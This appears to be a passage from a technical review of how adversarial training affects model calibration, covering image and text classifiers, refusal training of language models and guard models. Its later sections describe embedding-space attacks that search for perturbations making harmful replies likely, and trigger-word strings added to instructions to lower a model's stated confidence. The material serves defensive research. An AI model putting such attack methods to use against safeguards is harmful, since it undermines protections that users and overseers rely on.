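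This result therefore does not show that adversarial training causes underconfidence, and on these images it suggests the opposite. The evidence is also weak, because the preprint's two main comparison tables are empty and its explanation of the sign of its calibration score contradicts the formula. The preprint does report that models trained with one method, which adds a term to reduce confidence on perturbed images, were underconfident under PGD attack. The added term is probably the reason, rather than adversarial training as such.

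A related method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, gives adversarial images softer labels to reduce the model's confidence in them. Qin and colleagues found that, on clean images, this method made little difference to ECE on CIFAR-10 (2.37%, compared with 2.49% for ordinary training) but worsened calibration on CIFAR-100 (7.95%, compared with 6.11%). ECE measures the size of calibration errors but not their direction, so it is unclear whether the CIFAR-100 model was underconfident.

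### Text training that asks for uncertainty

The clearest claim of underconfidence in a text classifier concerns a method of this second kind. Kong and colleagues wanted BERT to give low confidence to texts unlike its training data. They could not train on every such text, so they used perturbed embeddings as substitutes. Their off-manifold regularizer moves a training text's embeddings in the direction that increases the loss, then trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all classes at the new point. "Off-manifold" means that the perturbation is meant to move the embeddings outside the region where real texts lie.

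If X″ is the perturbed text and H is the entropy of the output, which is largest when all classes have equal probability, the loss with this regularizer is

$$-\log p(y\mid X)-\lambda\,H\bigl(p(\cdot\mid X'')\bigr).$$

This regularizer and FreeLB both use the gradient to find a harmful perturbation, but they train the model towards opposite outputs on the perturbed text. FreeLB sets a target probability of 100% for the original label, while the regularizer sets a target of 1/K for each of the K classes. The smoothness penalty in SMART trains the model to keep its output the same under perturbation, whatever that output is.

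The distance of the perturbation is crucial for the regularizer. If X″ lies far from real text, a model can be confident on X and uncertain on X″. If the two points are so close that the model gives them the same output, the two terms of the loss conflict. Suppose that there are 15 classes, λ = 1, and the model gives the correct class the probability p and divides the rest equally among the others. The loss is then lowest where

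$$\frac1p=\log\frac{14\,p}{1-p},$$

which gives p ≈ 0.43. A model that classified every text correctly would have a confidence of only 43%. Under the same conditions, FreeLB's loss would be lowest at 100%.

Kong and colleagues report underconfidence in experiments that varied the size of the perturbation on newsgroup posts and scientific articles. The ECE rose sharply with very small perturbations, and they explain that the perturbed points were then too close to real text, which made the model underconfident. This explanation agrees with the calculation above, but the ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and Kong and colleagues published neither mean confidence nor a signed gap for these runs.

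Their default setting lets each entry of the embeddings change by up to 0.001. For a post of 150 word pieces, the whole perturbation can be about 0.34 long. At a tenth of this setting, it can be at most 0.034 long. Zhu and Rao's FreeLB models learned to give training sentences their original labels under perturbations well above that length, up to 0.12. The models and datasets differ, but perturbations of similar length can evidently be used to teach a model to be either certain or uncertain.

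At the default setting, the regularizer seems to have reduced overconfidence without reversing it. Used alone, it lowered the ECE from 9.24% to 6.51% on 15 newsgroups and from 11.61% to 7.98% on all 20, while accuracy fell by 0.9 and 0.7 points. If the models were still overconfident in every bin, their mean confidence fell by about four points on both datasets. The full method, which also trains on interpolated texts with softened labels, had ECEs of 3.69% and 4.43%.

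Hu and Khan (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification*, report a similar problem with a variant of the regularizer. Their version of BERT outputs an amount of evidence for each class as well as class probabilities, so it can distinguish a text with conflicting evidence from one with hardly any. They train the model to output little evidence on perturbed embeddings. They write that when the perturbation is too small, the perturbed points may be too close to real text and "may harm the confidence of the ID region", meaning the confidence on texts like those in training.

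They measured how well the model recognizes unfamiliar texts. With a suitable perturbation, the regularizer made it much easier to tell IMDB reviews from the SST film-review sentences used in training. At a threshold that caught 90% of the unfamiliar texts, the false alarm rate fell from 68.0% to 13.3%. Perturbations that were too small made detection worse. This is weaker support for underconfidence than the rise in ECE in the earlier study, because poor detection can have causes other than low confidence on familiar text.

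### The sign of the gap after standard training on text

Published averages for standard adversarial training on text suggest overconfidence. On Raina and colleagues' clean film reviews, the confidence gap was positive after PGD, ASCC and DDi-AT training, and Zuo and colleagues describe SMART as overconfident on SST-2.

It is less certain whether models trained with FreeLB or random synonym replacement are overconfident or underconfident. The FreeLB model would be underconfident on the same film reviews only if its mean confidence were about eight points lower than the ordinary model's, and the indirect evidence shows no such drop. Synonym replacement changed the ECE so little that a general reversal to underconfidence is unlikely.

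The drop in RoBERTa-large's confidence after PGD training on CoLA doesn't establish a negative gap either, because that figure excludes the model's mistakes.

Other settings can still produce underconfidence. A sufficiently heavy smoothness penalty flattens the predicted probabilities, and a loose bound on the loss over all substitutions can too. In both cases training favors small logits, as in the example with two overlapping classes.

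### Does fitting the perturbed examples explain the difference?

One explanation for the contrast between images and text is that text models can fit their perturbed training examples, while many image models cannot. Pretrained encoders bring the robust training loss close to zero on the datasets where Zhu and Rao measured it, so training can continue to increase their confidence. An image network that still misclassifies many perturbed training images incurs a large loss when it is confident in those predictions, so it may settle at a lower confidence overall.

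Several results fit this explanation. The network mentioned above, which classified 79.8% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, got only 43.9% right under attack. This suggests that the usual image attacks are hard to withstand, although accuracy on test images doesn't measure how well the network fitted its training set. Grabinski and colleagues also cite earlier work in which larger networks fitted adversarial training images better. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, the smallest perturbations, which should be the easiest to fit, improved calibration without any clear loss of confidence.

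The explanation is still an inference from separate experiments. Zhu and Rao measured how well encoders fit perturbed sentences but not the encoders' confidence gaps, and the two image studies measured confidence or calibration without relating it to the robust training loss. A low training loss also doesn't determine confidence on new inputs, where calibration is measured.

Two other differences could produce the same contrast by affecting confidence in some way other than through the fit to perturbed examples. Developers of image models usually choose perturbations large enough to protect against attacks and accept lower clean accuracy, while FreeLB and SMART use small perturbations to improve clean accuracy. Text encoders also start from extensive pretraining and need only a few passes through the labelled data, while many image networks train from random parameters for 100 passes or more.

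Fine-tuning the same encoder with increasingly large perturbations, and recording the robust training loss and the signed confidence gap on clean test text, could separate these possibilities. If underconfidence comes from failing to fit the perturbed examples, the gap should become negative only at perturbation sizes where the training loss stays well above zero. Training for longer at a fixed perturbation size should also make the model more confident as it begins to fit those examples. If confidence fell with larger perturbations even while the encoder fitted all the perturbed examples, there would have to be another cause, such as a flatter output around each text.

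## Adversarial training of generative language models

A generative language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. Adversarial training of these models also tends to have a different purpose than it does for classifiers, namely to make them refuse harmful requests even when someone alters the prompt to prevent a refusal. How well calibrated a model is after this training depends on how its confidence is defined.

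### Three kinds of confidence

In a multiple-choice question, the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D can serve as class probabilities. Confidence and ECE are then defined as they are for a classifier.

When the model answers in its own words, it gives a probability to the whole sequence of T tokens:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The probability a language model assigns to a sequence is the probability of one exact wording, which can be far below the probability of the answer it expresses. A sequence of ten tokens, each with a probability of 95%, has a probability of about 60%. If a model assigns 50% to "Paris" and 40% to "It is Paris", it assigns a total of 90% to the same answer.

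The model can also state its confidence in words, such as "80%", when a user asks for it. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, define this stated confidence as a number that comes only from the output text. It is therefore available even for commercial models that don't expose their internal probabilities. But because the number is generated text, it may not match the probability the model assigns to its answer.

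Adversarial training can bring one measure of a language model's confidence closer to its accuracy while moving another further away. Suppose a model answers 80% of multiple-choice questions correctly, gives its chosen options an average probability of 90%, and always states a confidence of 80%. Adversarial training then lowers its accuracy to 75% and the average option probability to 78%, but doesn't change its stated confidence. The gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 10 points to 3 for option probabilities and grows from 0 to 5 for stated confidence.

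### Training a model to refuse

The most direct way to train a model against harmful prompts is to search for prompts that break its refusals and train on them. This search takes a lot of computation, and *continuous* adversarial training avoids it by perturbing the prompt's embeddings instead, as *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* that an earlier method based on discrete prompt attacks needs 299 times as much computation as theirs.

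Each harmful prompt in their training data comes with a harmful reply ŷ and a safe reply y, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The attack takes ten gradient steps to find the perturbation δ that makes the harmful reply most likely. It can move each token's embedding by between 5% and 10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. Training then minimizes the average of

$$-\log p(y\mid X+\delta;\theta)\;+\;\log p(\hat y\mid X+\delta;\theta)\;-\;\log p(y_u\mid X_u;\theta).$$

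The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful reply less likely. The third is an ordinary loss on harmless conversations (X_u, y_u), which keeps the model from refusing everything.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) applies a similar idea to the model's hidden activations. It splits the model into two parts, the first turning text into hidden activations and the second turning those activations into output probabilities. A projected gradient search perturbs the activations between the two parts, within a set distance. The training data again pair harmless replies with harmful ones.

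These objectives differ from FreeLB's in two ways that matter for calibration. First, FreeLB searches for any perturbation that makes the correct label less likely, while the refusal methods search for one that produces a particular harmful reply. Second, the correct label varies across FreeLB's training texts, and the model may get it wrong, while the right reply to Xhonneux and colleagues' harmful examples is always the same refusal. These harmful examples therefore can't teach the model how often its factual answers are right, and any effect on its confidence in those answers is a side effect of changing parameters that all tasks share.

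### Refusal as a prediction

The probability of refusing can itself be well or badly calibrated, if a refusal counts as a prediction that the request is harmful. Suppose that a fraction *h* of a group of training requests is harmful, that the model can't tell the harmful ones from the others, and that it either refuses, with probability *r*, or complies. If the perturbation is left out and every request has the same weight, the average loss is

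$$-h\log r+h\log(1-r)-(1-h)\log(1-r).$$

Without the middle term, the loss is lowest at r = h, which is perfectly calibrated. With it, the lowest point for h below one half is

$$r=\frac{h}{1-h}.$$

If 40% of the requests are harmful, the model refuses with a probability of 67%, so it is overconfident by 27 points. If 20% are harmful, it complies with a probability of 75%, but complying is right 80% of the time, so it is slightly underconfident. If 50% or more are harmful, the probability of refusal goes to 100%.

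The middle term has this effect because its gradient with respect to the logits doesn't shrink as training succeeds. For a reply of one token with probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to that token's logit is 1 − p. This falls to zero in the first term as the refusal becomes certain, but rises to 1 in the middle term as the harmful reply becomes impossible, so the loss can always be lowered further. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cut-offs beyond which the gradient of either term shrinks to a thousandth of its size. With a refusal cut-off at a log-probability of −0.5, for example, training would nearly stop raising the refusal's probability at 61%. They also tried replacing the middle term with −log(1 − p), whose gradient does shrink to zero, but found a considerably worse balance between safety and usefulness.

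Their second method, CAPO, uses a squared loss with a finite target. The loss is lowest when, under attack, the odds of the refusal against the harmful reply are e^{1/(2β)} times the original model's odds on the unperturbed prompt. At β = 0.25, this factor is about 7.4. The loss therefore does not reward ever more certain refusals, although calibration on borderline requests would still depend on the original model's odds and on β.

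### What the refusal experiments measure

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They measured the success rate of attacks, accuracy on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and ARC, conversation quality, and the number of refusals on 40 harmless requests. None of these measures compares the models' probabilities with their accuracy, so they can't show whether refusal training changed calibration. Someone could compute an ECE from the multiple-choice tests by recording the probability of each option as well as the answers.

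Such a measurement would have to account for refusals of harmless questions. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the earlier method based on discrete attacks often produced these refusals when prompts used the model's normal chat format. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at 90% confidence and gets 70 right. After training, it refuses 20 of them, including 15 it had got wrong. It now gets 65 of the remaining 80 right, or 81%, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy falls from 20 points to about 9, even though the probabilities of the answers it still gives haven't changed. Calibration scores for models trained to refuse therefore need to be reported with the refusal rate.

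### Measured ECE after embedding-space training

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, report ECE after adversarial training. They used PGD on perturbed embeddings to train their comparison model to give correct answers rather than refusals. The table gives results in percent, first for ordinary training and then for adversarial training. The perturbed texts include paraphrases, small word edits and a smaller share of adversarial edits.

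| Task | Accuracy, clean text | Accuracy, perturbed text | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 74.2 → 73.1 | 61.8 → 69.8 | 14.2 → 15.7 |
| Inference | 81.1 → 80.3 | 69.3 → 75.1 | 10.9 → 12.8 |
| Topic classification | 88.3 → 87.1 | 74.1 → 80.7 | 8.8 → 10.3 |

The ECE rose by 1.5 to 1.9 points on all three tasks, while clean accuracy fell by about one point. If the models were overconfident in every bin and the ECE was measured on clean text, the fall in accuracy accounts for most of the increase on question answering and topic classification, and for less than half on inference. The rest would come from a rise in mean confidence of 0.4, 0.3 and 1.1 points respectively. Lower accuracy also explained most of the change in Raina and colleagues' result for PGD on film reviews. Temperature scaling of the ordinary models halved the ECE on each task.

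The agreement adds little because the preprint is weak evidence. It doesn't name its models or datasets, and describes the data only in general terms, such as "a standard open-domain QA benchmark". It also doesn't report how much its results vary across training runs, so the differences could be noise.

It is also unclear how Hiremath and Hiremath measured confidence. They write that confidence for language models is often computed as one minus the ratio of the output's entropy to its maximum, but they don't say whether they used this or the probability of the predicted class. For two classes at 90% and 10%, the entropy formula gives a confidence of 53%, so a perfectly calibrated model would appear underconfident by 37 points. The proof of the preprint's central theorem also reverses an inequality, concluding from λH ≥ ψ that −ψ ≤ −λH. This error doesn't affect the measurements, but it is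 a reason for caution about the rest of the preprint. The experiments cover tasks with set answers and leave out open-ended generation.

### Training for agreement across paraphrases

A guard model is a language model that judges whether another model's reply is safe. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, trained six guard models to give the same safety score to a reply and to paraphrases of it written by another language model. This method uses natural text to make the scores stable under small changes in input, which is also a goal of adversarial training, but it isn't adversarial training because it doesn't search for the wording that most disrupts the score.

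The method needs no labels. It combines the guard model's scores for a set of paraphrases into one target, then trains the model to move every score towards it. The target is usually somewhat below the middle of the scores, on the cautious side. The table shows results before and after this training on BeaverTails, a set of replies with human safety labels. The last column gives the best-fitting temperature for each model, capped at 5.

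| Guard model | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Fitted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Guard 1B | 68.4 → 71.6 | 28.7 → 18.6 | 5.0 → 2.8 |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 72.5 → 74.6 | 25.6 → 18.2 | 5.0 → 3.2 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 47.8 → 49.0 | 48.4 → 42.8 | 5.0 → 5.0 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 47.6 → 48.6 | 48.4 → 44.4 | 5.0 → 5.0 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 80.1 → 80.5 | 4.7 → 9.0 | 1.13 → 0.75 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 81.2 → 83.3 | 8.7 → 13.0 | 0.96 → 0.57 |

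The ECE fell for the four models that were badly overconfident and rose for the two that were fairly well calibrated. Pinneri and Louizos write that the training maintains Granite Guardian's calibration, but it got worse in their results. The fitted temperatures below 1 suggest that both Granite models became underconfident.

Lower confidence would explain both results. If the LLaMA Guard and ShieldGemma models were overconfident in every bin, their mean confidence fell by 3 to 7 points, which brought it closer to their accuracy. The Granite models had little overconfidence to reduce.

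Pinneri and Louizos's comparison of targets gives reason to doubt the deeper connection they see between consistency and calibration. Only the cautious target lowered the average ECE over the six models, from 27.3% to 24.2%. With the plain mean of the paraphrase scores as the target, the models often changed their verdicts even less between wordings, but the average ECE stayed at 27.3%. With the median, it rose to 28.7%. The choice of target seems to matter more for calibration than agreement does, perhaps because lower targets correct guard models that too readily classify replies as safe.

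Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning. A language model checked whether each pair of texts was equivalent, but on a benchmark with human similarity ratings, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met the chosen standard. A stricter confidence filter raised this to 83%. Forcing the same score on texts that should have different scores pulls both scores towards the middle, which could have contributed to the Granite models' underconfidence.

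### Stated confidence under attack

Obadinma and Zhu attacked the confidence that models state in words. They mainly used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, neither of which they had trained adversarially, and asked general, medical and yes-or-no questions. Their attacks reword a question or add text to the instructions, keeping the changes that lower the stated confidence. One attack, which replaces, swaps or removes words at random, lowered average confidence by 7.6 points, but it also changed 42% of the right answers and 74% of the wrong ones. The strongest attack added a string of trigger words to Llama-3-8B's instructions and lowered average confidence by up to 29.5 points.

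Without such a search, stated confidence changes little when the input changes. Obadinma and Zhu removed words from the questions, starting with the most important ones. The answers changed more and more as words were removed, but average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level even after most of the question was gone. High confidence on a question that has lost its content suggests overconfidence.

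Obadinma and Zhu report notable underconfidence after their attacks, whereas word-substitution attacks left Raina and colleagues' film-review classifiers extremely overconfident. At least part of this difference arises because Obadinma and Zhu's attacks searched for low stated confidence, while the attacks on the classifiers searched for wrong labels. Obadinma and Zhu's attacks also widened the gap between stated confidence and token probabilities, so neither measure can substitute for the other on attacked text.

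The defences they tested change or filter the prompt, not the model. Paraphrasing the prompt and averaging over randomly altered copies both shifted stated confidence on most questions, including those without an attack, and did little to undo the attacks. Adversarial training would act on stated confidence directly only if its training targets included it. The refusal objectives above don't include it, so their effect on stated confidence is hard to predict and has to be measured separately.
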